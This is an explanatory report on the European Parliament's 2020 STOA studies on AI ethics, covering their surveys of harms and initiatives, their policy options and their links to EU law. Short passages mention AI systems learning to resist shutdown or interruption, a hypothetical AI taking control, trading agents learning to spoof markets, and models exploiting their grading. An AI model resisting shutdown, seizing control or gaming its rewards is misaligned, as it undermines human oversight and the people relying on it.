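# The European Parliament's 2020 studies on AI ethics: what they surveyed, what they proposed and what became law

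## Why the European Parliament commissioned studies on AI ethics

In 2020 the European Parliament published two studies on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Both came from its technology assessment panel, the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, known as STOA after its earlier name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. *The ethics of artificial intelligence: Issues and initiatives* (the March study), by six authors, surveys the harms that people feared from AI and the organisations and declarations created in response, then looks for what these had missed. *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy* (the June study), by a single author, aims more narrowly to turn ethical principles into steps that a public body, or a company supplying one, can take and document before it uses an AI system.

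In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues (2020) define AI ethics as concerned with how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave to minimise the harms AI can do through poor design, inappropriate use or deliberate misuse. They borrowed their definition of AI from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which defined it as systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. This definition is broad, but in 2020 people had in mind examples such as face recognition, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and software that forecasts crime. Bird and colleagues wrote that all existing systems were "narrow", typically able to do only one specialised task. General-purpose chatbots reached a mass public more than two years later.

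### STOA and its studies

Technology assessment is the study of what a new technology does to society, usually for the benefit of people who have to legislate about it. The Parliament started STOA in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot and made it permanent in September 1988, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. (EPTA is the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, which links offices of this kind.)

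The panel's 27 members are politicians nominated by eleven parliamentary committees for renewable terms of two and a half years, according to the European Parliament's *History and mission*. The panel was slightly smaller while the two studies were under way, with 25 members when a new panel met in October 2019 (Kuljanic and Millar, 2019). At that meeting, the panel kept Eva Kaili, a Greek member of the Socialists and Democrats group, as chair, a post she held from 2017 to 2021. Christian Ehler, a German member of the European People's Party and one of her vice-chairs, later took over, and the panel re-elected him in October 2024 (Filote and Furman, 2024).

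Any member of the Parliament (MEP) or committee can propose a project. The European Parliament's *Projects* lists the four criteria by which the panel judges proposals: relevance to the Parliament's work, scientific and technological interest, strategic importance, and the availability of scientific evidence on the subject. The panel may accept, modify, merge or reject proposals, and it makes the final decision on the specification. Staff of the Scientific Foresight Unit then manage the work. The unit is part of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department, but it mostly hires outside universities, institutes, consultancies or individual scholars to do the research.

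STOA's budget is small. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *STOA Annual Report 2021* (2022), STOA had up to €650,000 to spend in 2021, the year after the two studies, and committed €428,120 to 17 projects as well as workshops, peer review and international cooperation. Peer review accounted for 0.3% of the total. For 15 new studies, STOA negotiated with a single candidate, which was quicker than reopening its framework contract with a pool of 18 contractors. The mix may have been different for the 2020 studies, but these figures give some idea of how STOA studies are produced. They are reports commissioned from experts and may not have gone through the checks of a scientific journal.

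A full study runs to about 100 pages and comes with an options brief. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *STOA* (2014) described the brief as a four-page paper that evaluates policy options, which are measures that the Parliament might take or call for. The study explains the subject and gives the evidence. An MEP who has ten minutes before a committee meeting can read the brief to see the options.

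Neither document expresses the Parliament's view. The March study carries a disclaimer that its content is "the sole responsibility of its author(s)", and STOA prints the same words in its other studies. The text is background material for MEPs and their staff. The policy options are therefore suggestions from outside authors and do not commit MEPs to anything.

Under the EU treaties, the Commission proposes nearly all legislation, and the Parliament then amends, approves or rejects it together with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. For an option in a STOA study to become law, it first needs the support of MEPs, who can ask the Commission to act, and then of the Commission itself. STOA's first foresight project, a 2016 study of robots and other "cyber-physical systems", helped the Legal Affairs Committee prepare one such request, a resolution of 16 February 2017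 in which MEPs called on the Commission to propose rules on robotics and AI (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017).

STOA's impact is hard to assess, according to EPTA's account, because legislation seldom quotes studies and policy-makers consult many sources. The European Parliament (2020) listed STOA briefings and studies among the documents it had regard to in a report on AI ethics, but the list shows little more than that the drafters knew of the material. If a later law resembles an option from one of the two studies, that alone is weak evidence that the study caused the resemblance.

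### Many principles and no AI law

Between the 2017 resolution and the two studies, Europe gained many sets of ethical principles for AI but no statute. Bird and colleagues counted at least 22 sets of principles for robotics and AI published since January 2017 by campaign groups, academics, professional bodies, companies and governments. They attributed this increase to the spread of AI-driven phone applications, the technology's growing use in fields such as policing, healthcare and finance, and the prospect of an AI "arms race" between countries.

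Hasselbalch (2019), in *Making sense of data ethics*, linked the growth of data ethics initiatives to EU lawmaking. They multiplied in the last years of negotiation over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and in the period after its adoption. She saw them as places where interest groups bargain over future rules. In her view they complement law and can prompt new legislation, though critics suspected them of weakening it.

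Existing law applied to AI. The GDPR governed personal data, including data used in machine learning, and the general rules on discrimination and product safety also applied to software. But the EU had no law written for AI. In early 2019 it was still unclear what such a law would look like, and there was no internationally agreed definition of AI. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence ante portas* (2019), a STOA briefing, presented MEPs with a choice between a precautionary approach and legal experiments such as regulatory "sandboxes", in which developers try out a product under supervision.

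On 20 March 2019, a year before the March 2020 study came out, STOA and the Parliament's civil liberties committee held a workshop on AI and human rights. In its announcement, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2019) asked whether the field needed legally binding norms in place of "soft law" (unenforceable guidelines and codes). *Does artificial intelligence threaten human rights?* (Kritikos, 2019) reports that the panellists thought it did, at least for decisions made with AI. They also agreed that there was no established method for tracking AI's effects on human rights.

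On 13 February 2020 the panel adopted a list of priorities with AI and other disruptive technologies at the top. Six days later the Commission published a white paper that suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI. In September, Evas (2020) of the EPRS argued in *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* that common EU legislation on AI ethics could strengthen the internal market and give the EU a strategic advantage.

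The law that eventually followed was the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk, with the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May, and both signed it on 13 June.

### The EU guidelines and the OECD principles

Two of the documents in circulation matter most for understanding the studies. Bird and colleagues checked both for gaps, and the June study builds on one of them.

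A group of 52 experts, whom the Commission appointed after adopting an AI strategy in April 2018, wrote the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Larsson, *AI in the EU*, 2021). The group released a draft in December 2018 and the final text on 8 April 2019. The draft is presumably why the March study's executive summary dates the framework to 2018. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but they leave lawfulness to existing law and address the other two. They derive seven requirements from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), then provide a list of questions that developers can use to check their own systems.

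The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019. Its 36 members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD adopted five principles and five recommendations to governments. The table pairs each of the seven EU requirements with the closest OECD principle.

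| EU requirement (April 2019) | What it asks for | Nearest OECD principle (May 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions about a system, and someone can step in or overrule it | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attack, works accurately and has a fallback when it fails | Robustness, security and safety |
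| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data and control its quality and who has access to it | Human-centred values and fairness, which includes privacy |
| Transparency | Developers can trace and explain decisions, and people know that they are dealing with an AI system | Transparency and explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible and consult those affected | Human-centred values and fairness |
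| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress | Accountability |

The EU and OECD lists overlap heavily and differ mainly in how finely they divide the subject. The EU experts gave privacy and human oversight separate headings, while the OECD included them in a broad principle on human values. The OECD also put growth into its first principle and recommended that governments prepare workers for changes in the labour market, a task the seven EU requirements do not assign to anyone.

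Both frameworks were voluntary. A government that adopted the OECD principles made a political commitment with no legal force. Companies could choose whether to endorse or follow the EU guidelines, which gave no authority the power to inspect their AI systems or fine them.

### The authors and their questions

At the time, STOA had produced more than 20 publications on AI in two years, according to *Artificial intelligence is revolutionising our future* (Kuljanic and Lipp, 2020). In June 2020 it also published a general study of AI techniques, impacts and possible responses (*Artificial intelligence*, Boucher, 2020) and a study by the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor on how the GDPR affects AI. Kaili proposed both of the ethics studies.

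Eleanor Bird, Jasmin Fox-Skelly, Nicola Jenner, Ruth Larbey, Emma Weitkamp and Alan Winfield wrote the March study, which lists them collectively under the Science Communication Unit of the University of the West of England in Bristol. Winfield is a roboticist who also worked at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. According to Kritikos (2020), in *Mapping the AI ethics initiatives terrain*, STOA wanted the study to map both the ethical concerns and the initiatives that addressed them. In their closing analysis, Bird and colleagues also asked whether the EU guidelines and the OECD principles were sufficient for the problems they had found.

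They relied mainly on published literature and documents, and thanked two interviewees, Jack Stilgoe of University College London's department of science and technology studies and John C. Havens of the ethics initiative run by the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. That initiative is among those the study surveys. An early notice from the University of the West of England, *EU Parliament*, announced two case studies, on healthcare and self-driving cars. The published version has a third, on warfare.

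EPTA's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* lists the project as running from January to March 2020, but the survey describes initiatives and national strategies as they stood in May 2019. Its information was therefore about ten months old on publication, at a time when new principles were appearing every few weeks.

Aimee van Wynsberghe, then at Delft University of Technology and co-director of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, wrote the June study. Kritikos (2020) reports in *Artificial intelligence* that her central question was how to get from AI ethics to specific policy and legislation. She addressed public administrations that want to use AI and the companies that build it for public use. According to EPTA's *Artificial intelligence*, she chose the public sector because it needs a high standard of transparency, respect for democratic values, and legitimacy.

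Van Wynsberghe also sat on the Commission's expert group and had helped write the guidelines she was building on. She therefore knew what they left undone, but she was a less detached judge of whether they were the right starting point. Kritikos recorded that she presented preliminary results at the March 2019 workshop and made her main proposals there, which were data hygiene certification, ethics impact assessments and accountability reports. The expert group published its final guidelines 19 days later.

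## The March 2020 study: the harms and initiatives it catalogued

Bird and colleagues drew mainly on academic papers and news reports for the harms, and on websites, declarations and government documents for the responses. The study uses remarks from the two interviews to introduce some of its subsections, without analysing the remarks. Stilgoe called inequality the biggest question around AI and said that debates on AI ethics normally leave it out. Havens objected that people still judged "AI for good" by measures built around GDP. Bird and colleagues also updated the May 2019 survey with a few later events, up to October of that year.

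### Six areas of impact

The authors sorted the harms into effects on society, human psychology, the financial system, the legal system, the environment and trust.

The study gives the most space to effects on society, including jobs, inequality, privacy, bias and democracy. Forecasts about jobs conflicted. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne calculated in 2013 that 47% of US workers would probably see their jobs automated within 20 years. When the Pew Research Center asked 1,896 experts in 2014, 48% expected robots and software to displace large numbers of workers, while 52% thought that technology would not destroy more jobs than it created by 2025. The study reports both views without choosing between them. Its evidence on bias was firmer. A tool that Amazon built to rank job applicants learned to favour men and to mark down applications from universities with many female students.

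The study's discussion of psychology relies on experiments by the sociologist Nicholas Christakis and his colleagues. In one, small groups laid railway tracks in a virtual world with a humanoid robot that sometimes made mistakes and apologised for them. These groups worked together better than the control groups. In another, several thousand people played an online game in which they could keep their money or give it to neighbours, and the researchers doubled every gift. Two thirds of the players were generous at first, but after the researchers added a few selfish bots, the human players eventually stopped cooperating. But the bots posed as human players, so the result may have as much to do with selfish neighbours as with machines.

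The main financial case is Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On 1 August 2012 its automated trading program was processing 212 small customer orders when it sent millions of orders to the stock market by mistake. It made more than four million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost $460 million, and its own shares fell by almost 75%. Nothing in this account suggests that the program had learned or adapted, so the case is better evidence about fast automation than about AI in particular. The study also covers market manipulation and tacit collusion. In simulated markets, trading agents have learned "spoofing", which means placing orders they will never carry out in order to mislead other traders. Pricing programs might also keep prices high without any agreement, because each program can match a rival's price cut at once, leaving the rival no reason to make it.

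The legal chapter deals mostly with criminal liability. A crime normally requires a voluntary act and a guilty mind, and it is doubtful that software can have either. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models in 2010, which Bird and colleagues took from a later summary by another writer:

- **Perpetrator via another.** The law treats the AI system like a child or an animal that someone has told to commit a crime. The programmer or user who gave the instruction is guilty.
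- **Natural probable consequence.** A system with a legitimate purpose commits an offence anyway. An example is a factory robot that injures a worker because it mistakes the worker for a threat to its task. The programmers may be liable as accomplices if they knew that such an offence was a natural or probable result of their design.
- **Direct liability.** The law attributes both the act and the guilty mind to the system itself. This is easiest for offences such as speeding, where prosecutors need not prove intent, but it is unclear whom a court would then punish.

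Liability that depends on knowledge also gives developers a reason not to find out what their system does, because the less they know, the more easily they can deny responsibility for it. The March 2020 study makes this point, citing evidence that R. Williams gave to a House of Lords committee in 2017. Lawmakers could remove the incentive by dropping the requirement of fault, as they often do for defective products. Williams opposed this for crimes, arguing that intent or knowledge is too important a condition of guilt to drop just because it is hard to prove.

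The environmental chapter covers mining, electronic waste and energy use, along with some benefits, such as self-driving cars that might use up to 20% less fuel by driving economically.

Trust is a looser category than the other five, since it includes fairness, transparency, accountability and control. The study's example for transparency is a Houston program that rated teachers by comparing their students' test scores with state averages. Teachers with low ratings risked losing their jobs, but they could not check the calculation because the SAS Institute, which built the software, treated it as a trade secret. The teachers went to court. One partial remedy is to tell people what would have changed a decision without revealing how the program works. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused a mortgage on an income of £30,000 but would have granted it on £45,000.

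In its discussion of control, the March 2020 study covered ways to shut down a system that resists. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had worked out how to keep certain learning systems from learning to block an interruption. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz replied that interrupting a system with a "big red button" comes too late, because the system has already gone wrong by then. They wanted a component to test the system continually in a simulated world, and to stay hidden so that the system could not learn about the tests.

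### Healthcare, self-driving cars and warfare

Three case studies apply these concerns to particular fields. The healthcare study includes a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications and rated people with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment prevented complications, and the program had learned from the good results without accounting for that treatment. Medical staff overruled the program, and the authors wrote that sending those patients home on its advice would have been negligent. They also expected that a hospital could be negligent for failing to use AI.

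The study's main concern about self-driving cars was the lack of independent accident data. Only California required companies that tested cars on public roads to disclose how often a human driver had to take over for safety reasons. In 2018 this happened once every 11,017 miles for Waymo's cars and once every 1.15 miles for Apple's. Critics said that vague rules let companies leave out some events, so even these figures were uncertain. The study recommended following the model of air accident investigation, in which independent investigators examine near misses as well as crashes.

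The warfare study describes a dispute over weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. One objection is that they cannot tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack is proportionate. Better technology might overcome this objection, and the researcher Daniel Lim expected that it one day would. It would not overcome Peter Asaro's objection that only a human may decide to kill, however accurate the machine. Some critics add that being killed by a machine is an affront to human dignity. Lim replied that people under threat of bombing do not care whether a human or a robot drops the bomb.

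### The 22 initiatives

The study then lists, in a table, 22 organisations and declarations that had responded to such concerns, with each one's location, main issues, publications and funding. The introduction also mentions 22 sets of principles, but that is a different list. Only eight entries in the table name a publication. The entries vary widely and include the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI; UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation; the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which van Wynsberghe co-directed; a British government advisory body; and Saidot, a Finnish company that sells tools for checking AI systems.

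The table's funding column shows that some of the money came from companies that the ethics bodies might need to criticise. Facebook gave $7.5 million over five years to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Germany, and Google funded AI4All, which works to bring under-represented groups into the field. The funding is "unknown" for seven entries and left blank for two more, the IEEE and Saidot. The list is also geographically narrow. Nine entries are in the United States, eleven are European, and Canada and Japan have one each. None are from China, India, Africa or Latin America.

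From these initiatives the authors drew 12 categories of harm. The table below gives an example of what an initiative proposed under each.

| Category | Main concern | Example of a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights and well-being | AI may not serve people's interests | IEEE: measure a system's success by its effect on well-being |
| Emotional harm | Manipulation, false intimacy, isolation | IEEE: let users opt in before a system "nudges" their behaviour |
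| Accountability and responsibility | Nobody answers for harm | IEEE: keep records of who is legally responsible for each system |
| Security, privacy, accessibility and transparency | Openness may conflict with data protection | IEEE: set levels of transparency that inspectors can test |
| Safety and trust | Systems act dangerously or lose public trust | IEEE: set up review boards in research institutions |
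| Social harm and social justice | Bias and exclusion | AI4All: bring under-represented groups into AI |
| Financial harm | AI removes jobs or makes them worse | UNI Global Union: create governance bodies that include unions and employers |
| Lawfulness and justice | Existing law may not fit AI | IEEE: deny AI systems legal personhood |
| Control and ethical use or misuse | People misuse AI or lose control of it | IEEE: put privacy warnings on devices that collect personal data |
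| Environmental harm and sustainability | AI damages nature | UNI Global Union: protect biodiversity and ecosystems |
| Informed use | People do not understand what they consent to | IEEE: assess how employers' data collection affects staff |
| Existential risk | An arms race, or AI with aims opposed to ours | Future of Life Institute: plan for long-term risks and avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons |

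The authors found the most agreement on human rights, accountability and transparency. They wrote that all the initiatives held that AI must not infringe basic rights and considered transparency and accountability important, and that the vast majority wanted auditors to be able to examine AI systems. The evidence that all the initiatives held these views is thin. For instance, the entry for the European Robotics Platform describes an industry-led body focused on competitiveness and innovation, lists no publication and mentions none of these principles.

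### Standards and national strategies

A technical standard can turn ethical principles into steps for a designer to follow. According to Bird and colleagues, the only published standard specifically on the ethics of robots and AI was BS 8611, a British standard from 2016. It lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The hazards include deception, addiction and loss of employment. A designer identifies the hazards that apply to a robot, assesses the risk of each and takes steps to reduce it. As a benchmark, using the robot should carry no more ethical risk than having a human do the same task. BS 8611 is guidance, so companies don't have to follow it.

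The IEEE had 14 working groups drafting further standards. One was working on how to make a system transparent to five audiences, including ordinary users, accident investigators and lawyers. Others dealt with bias, employers' use of data, machines that nudge people, safe failure and the reliability of news sources. These standards were all still drafts, so the study could describe their aims but not their effects.

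National strategies had more funding and focused mainly on growth. Canada published the first in March 2017, and Japan followed the same month. China's July 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Britain pledged almost £1 billion, and Germany promised 100 extra professorships. The authors found that industry and productivity were probably the most prominent shared themes, and that nearly every government promised more research funding.

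Attention to ethics varied much more. Denmark adopted six ethical principles and planned a data ethics council. Singapore appointed an advisory council and translated its principles into practical steps for businesses, such as ways to reduce bias in data. The United Arab Emirates had guidelines and a self-assessment tool for developers. Poland's preparatory report did not mention ethics. According to the study, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan left ethics out almost completely.

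### How reliable the survey is

Bird and colleagues did not say which databases or search terms they used, how they chose initiatives for the table, or how they arrived at 12 categories. Kritikos nevertheless described this part of the study as a "scoping review" of "all major ethical initiatives". A scoping review normally has a documented search, and readers cannot check whether the list is complete without a definition of "major".

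Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) had already made a more systematic comparison in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collecting 84 documents and coding the principles in each. They recorded who issued each document, where and when, for what audience, and how they had found it, for example by following citations or going through web search results 31 to 200, so another researcher can retrace their steps. They found no principle common to all 84 documents, although transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. This is a weaker consensus than the one in the March study, which does not cite their work.

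The March study also relies heavily on the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* because it was one of the most substantial documents available. The study cites it under all 12 categories and often gives its recommendations at length, while other initiatives receive a sentence or two. The study is therefore partly a summary of the IEEE's views, and readers cannot easily tell how many of the other 21 initiatives shared them.

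Some of the people involved in the study had worked on the initiatives it described. Havens helped to run the IEEE initiative, according to the acknowledgements. Winfield had helped to draft BS 8611 and chaired the IEEE working group on transparency. The study does not disclose Winfield's roles, yet its conclusion recommends both BS 8611 and the transparency standard as models for governments. Winfield had also helped to devise the "ethical black box", a recorder for robots and self-driving cars that the study presents as a solution. On the problem that crash investigators depend on manufacturers' data, the study cites a 2018 newspaper article by Stilgoe and Winfield. Readers in Parliament should have known that Winfield was recommending standards he had worked on, although this does not make the recommendations wrong, and a specialist in robot ethics was a sensible choice of author.

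The study also shows signs of haste. Its summary omits financial harm from the list of categories. It calls Mexico a South American country. One chapter dates the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by an Uber test car in Arizona, to March 2018, and another dates it to May. The study describes an American AI initiative as "expected soon" and then, a few pages later, describes its launch in February 2019. These errors do not affect the main findings, but they suggest that nobody fully reconciled the chapters.

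### Does ethics make a country competitive?

Bird and colleagues end the study by arguing that governments are unlikely to succeed in global competition if they do not take ethics seriously. Their main evidence is Singapore, which had made ethics a priority and came first in the 2019 Government AI Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights.

The index cannot support this conclusion. It combined factors such as technology skills, AI start-ups, data protection laws and whether a country had an AI strategy, but the study noted that it did not measure how well governments dealt with ethics. Other countries do not fit the pattern either. Japan came tenth, although the study described its strategy as almost ignoring ethics. India and Mexico had committed to ethics councils, and the United Arab Emirates had its self-assessment tool, but none of the three made the top ten. China was 21st,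 and the study predicted that it would rise because of its investments.

Japan is a less clear counterexample than it looks, because the March 2020 study seems to have judged it only by its industrial strategy. Jobin and colleagues listed a Japanese government advisory board's report on AI and society, also from March 2017, that has a section on ethical issues, so Japan may have been taking ethics seriously in a different document. This still does not support the argument that attention to ethics explains success, because it means the study did not reliably measure that attention.

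The study offers one other piece of evidence, that ethics is the first key point in the World Economic Forum's framework for national strategies. But the study's own summary of the framework lists four stages, starting with long-term priorities, and ethics is not among them. In any case, a recommendation to consider ethics is not evidence that doing so makes a country more competitive. There may be good moral reasons for a government to take AI ethics seriously, but the study does not show that it brings a competitive advantage.

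### Forecasts that aged

Bird and colleagues expected emotional harm to come mainly from robots. They discussed companions for elderly people, robotic pets and sex robots, and worried that users would become dependent on them, withdraw from other people or mistake a machine's responses for affection. They mentioned chatbots, including a "virtual girlfriend", only in passing. This was reasonable at the time, since they considered robots' conversational ability "extremely limited".

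Conversational software then improved much faster than robot bodies, and people formed attachments to it on their phones. Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. The lawsuits do not prove that the software caused the deaths, but they concern the kind of emotional harm to vulnerable users that the study had warned about, although no robot was involved. Some of the proposals it collected apply just as well to chat software, including the IEEE's call for extra protection for children, who cannot give informed consent to emotional manipulation.

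The March 2020 study's treatment of loss of control has aged worse. The study describes the fear that a very capable AI might take over resources and drive humanity extinct, and gives the example of a chess robot that learns to shoot people who switch it off at night. It then says, without citing a survey, that "most researchers agree this threat is unlikely to occur".

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began warning publicly that AI systems more intelligent than people might take control. A related concern in the field is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to exploit the grading. Hinton's warnings show that a leading specialist came to take seriously a danger described to MEPs as unlikely in the March study, but neither his warnings nor the study's uncited sentence establishes what most researchers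 believe.

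## The March 2020 study: the gaps it found and what the law did about them

After cataloguing the harms, Bird and colleagues checked which of them the two main international frameworks covered. These frameworks were the OECD principles and the EU framework, which they defined as a Commission communication of April 2018, with plans for investment and for social and economic change, and the ethics guidelines of April 2019.

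### How the frameworks compared

The table condenses the comparison in the study's sixth chapter.

| Issue | OECD principles | EU communication and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A general aim of good outcomes for the planet, with no method and no specific problem | Nothing in the communication; under the guidelines, developers should examine energy and resource use throughout the supply chain |
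| Human psychology | Nothing | Nothing in the communication; under the guidelines, developers should monitor effects on social relationships and skills, and systems should signal that their social behaviour is simulated |
| Inequality and bias | An aim of reducing economic, social and gender inequality, with little on how | A separate requirement on non-discrimination, with advice to train systems on representative data |
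| Democracy | A brief mention, with nothing on deepfakes or targeted manipulation | Nothing on threats to democracy in the communication; under the guidelines, AI should not undermine democratic processes or voting |
| Legal liability | Advice to adapt regulation in order to encourage innovation and competition | Covered in both documents, including product liability |
| Finance | Benefits only | Benefits only |

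The authors concluded that the "vast majority" of the issues were addressed "in some form" by at least one framework. They emphasised gaps in the coverage of AI's energy use, the unequal sharing of its benefits and the possible exploitation of workers. They added that no international framework dealt with AI-assisted financial crime.

An issue needed little attention to count as addressed "in some form". The OECD's general wish for good environmental outcomes was enough, although the OECD gave governments no means of achieving them. The EU's better results also came largely from the guidelines. The communication, which was the Commission's own policy, left out the environment, psychology and threats to democracy, so on those three issues the EU had only voluntary advice from a group of experts.

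The environmental gap was narrower than the study's summary suggests. In the options brief that accompanied the study, Bird and colleagues acknowledged that the guidelines' checklist both mentioned data centres' energy use and suggested environmental impact assessments. They objected that the guidelines did not make clear whether "prevention of harm" included using up resources or running on polluting energy. The guidelines directed developers to look at their energy use but did not require anyone to measure it or publish the result.

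The finding on finance may be true of frameworks written for AI, but EU law already covered some of the conduct. The Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, prohibits market manipulation by algorithmic trading, including spoofing, whether or not the trader uses AI. The brief proposes no measure for the harder case of a program that learns to manipulate a market without anyone intending it.

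The list of gaps also differs between parts of the work. The executive summary includes human psychology and democracy, but the final chapter concentrates on the environment and inequality. The options brief has no measures for emotional harm, although the study gave that subject its own category.

### The people who prepare the data

The options brief is most distinctive in its discussion of work. The study's sixth chapter had judged that both frameworks dealt capably with changes to the labour market, meaning mainly job losses and retraining. The brief discusses the jobs that AI creates, such as labelling objects in pictures to train self-driving cars to recognise them, interpreting questions that a chatbot could not handle, and reviewing offensive material to decide what a platform should delete.

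The authors considered the pay for these jobs unfair given the price of the finished products, and objected that many of the workers were in the "gig economy", outside the protection of labour law. Content moderators also had to watch violent pornography, cruelty and sometimes killings. A 2017 news report described symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder, along with panic attacks, burnout and poor counselling.

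The brief gives no wage figures and no estimate of how many people do this work, so it shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. It does identify a real omission, since the guidelines' checklist covered the tracing of data and methods but not of the labour behind them, and had no question about who benefits from a system. The brief's first reference is a June 2019 blog post by Winfield, *Energy and Exploitation: AIs dirty secrets*, whose title names the two gaps that the brief develops most fully.

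### What the options brief proposed

Some of the options were specific enough to write into law. Companies could be required to monitor their energy use, publish their carbon footprints and keep better track of where their energy comes from. Public bodies could use their purchasing rules to require suppliers to make their value chains traceable. Developers could carry the burden of proof, so that they would have to demonstrate a system's safety, environmental soundness or public benefit and regulators would not have to prove harm. The authors thought this would enforce high standards without telling developers how to meet them.

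Other options included a method but lacked details needed to apply it. The brief recommends life-cycle analysis, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, but does not specify who should carry it out or what should follow from a bad result. It also suggests that large companies report how they share the benefits of AI, on the model of Directive 2014/95/EU, an EU law that made some large companies report on social and environmental matters. That law is a workable model, but the brief counts profits, influence, data and solutions as benefits without explaining how a company would measure its sharing of them. Support for displaced workers could include retraining or a tax on AI, but the brief gives no tax rate or budget. Making workers' contributions visible in the finished product could raise the value of their work, but the brief does not specify what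 a buyer would see.

The boldest option was to declare that AI is "not a private good" and should be available for the benefit of all. This is an aspiration, and a legislator would have to decide whether it meant public ownership, compulsory licensing, higher taxes or only a sentence in a preamble. The brief gives no detail beyond the need for changes in culture and policy.

Two of the options for regulators are in tension. One would let companies interpret a set of principles for themselves and defend their approach to the regulator. The other would have a single regulatory body give national regulators prescriptive guidance, to keep them from applying conflicting standards. The two could work together if the guidance bound only the regulators, but the authors did not discuss how.

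### The carbon figure

To show why energy mattered, the brief says that training, tuning and experimenting with one language-processing system had a carbon footprint over seven times that of an average person in a year, and roughly 1.5 times that of an average car over its whole life, including fuel. It cites *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) for both figures. The first figure is right, but the second reverses the comparison, because the car has the larger footprint.

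| Source of emissions | CO₂ equivalent (pounds) | Share of a car's lifetime emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, one year | 11,023 | 9% |
| Average car, lifetime including fuel | 126,000 | 100% |
| Language-processing system, trained once | 39 | 0.03% |
| The same system, with tuning and experiments | 78,468 | 62% |
| Translation model, with automated search for the best design | 626,155 | 497% |

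The car's emissions are about 1.6 times the system's, so the sentence probably inverts the ratio. The brief could have used a much higher figure from the same table, which puts the automated design search at almost five times a car's lifetime emissions.

Strubell and colleagues calculated these numbers in three steps. They ran each model for up to a day and sampled the power that the processors drew. They multiplied this by the training time that the model's developers had reported, and by 1.58 to allow for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre. Finally they converted the energy into emissions at 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour, the US average:

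CO₂ equivalent in pounds = 0.954 × 1.58 × hours × watts ÷ 1,000

For BERT, an early Google language model, about 12,042 watts for 79 hours gives roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours and 1,438 pounds.

For the system in the brief, Strubell and colleagues used the logs of a research project that had run 4,789 training jobs in 172 days. The 78,468 pounds therefore represent the emissions from developing a method by trial and error, about 2,000 times those from training the finished system once. The figure for the design search is less certain because the original researchers had reported their search in terms of Google's own chips, which had no public power data. Strubell and colleagues instead estimated how much energy the search would have used on ordinary graphics processors.

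Correcting the ratio weakens the brief's illustration but not its case for monitoring, because the companies did not publish these numbers and outside researchers had to reconstruct them. The examples are also far too old and small to show how much energy AI uses now. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres accounted for up to 1.5% of the world's electricity demand in 2024, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion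 In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). These totals cover ordinary computing, such as web hosting and storage, as well as AI.

### The resolution of October 2020

The Legal Affairs Committee listed the March study by title, with four other STOA publications, in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). The list does not include the June study. MEPs adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The adopted text still names the March study, as can be seen in the Romanian version, the European Parliament's *Cadrul de aspecte etice asociate cu inteligența artificială, robotica și tehnologiile conexe* (2020). MEPs cited the study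 as a whole and did not connect any of its options to a particular demand.

The resolution called on the Commission to propose a regulation on the ethics of AI, and the committee had drafted one. Article 11 of that draft would have required a public authority to assess the environmental sustainability of every high-risk system and ensure measures were in place to reduce its effects on energy use, waste, natural resources and the climate. The committee also asked the Commission to study AI's carbon footprint, and suggested authorities could estimate a system's impact over its lifetime, including the extraction of materials.

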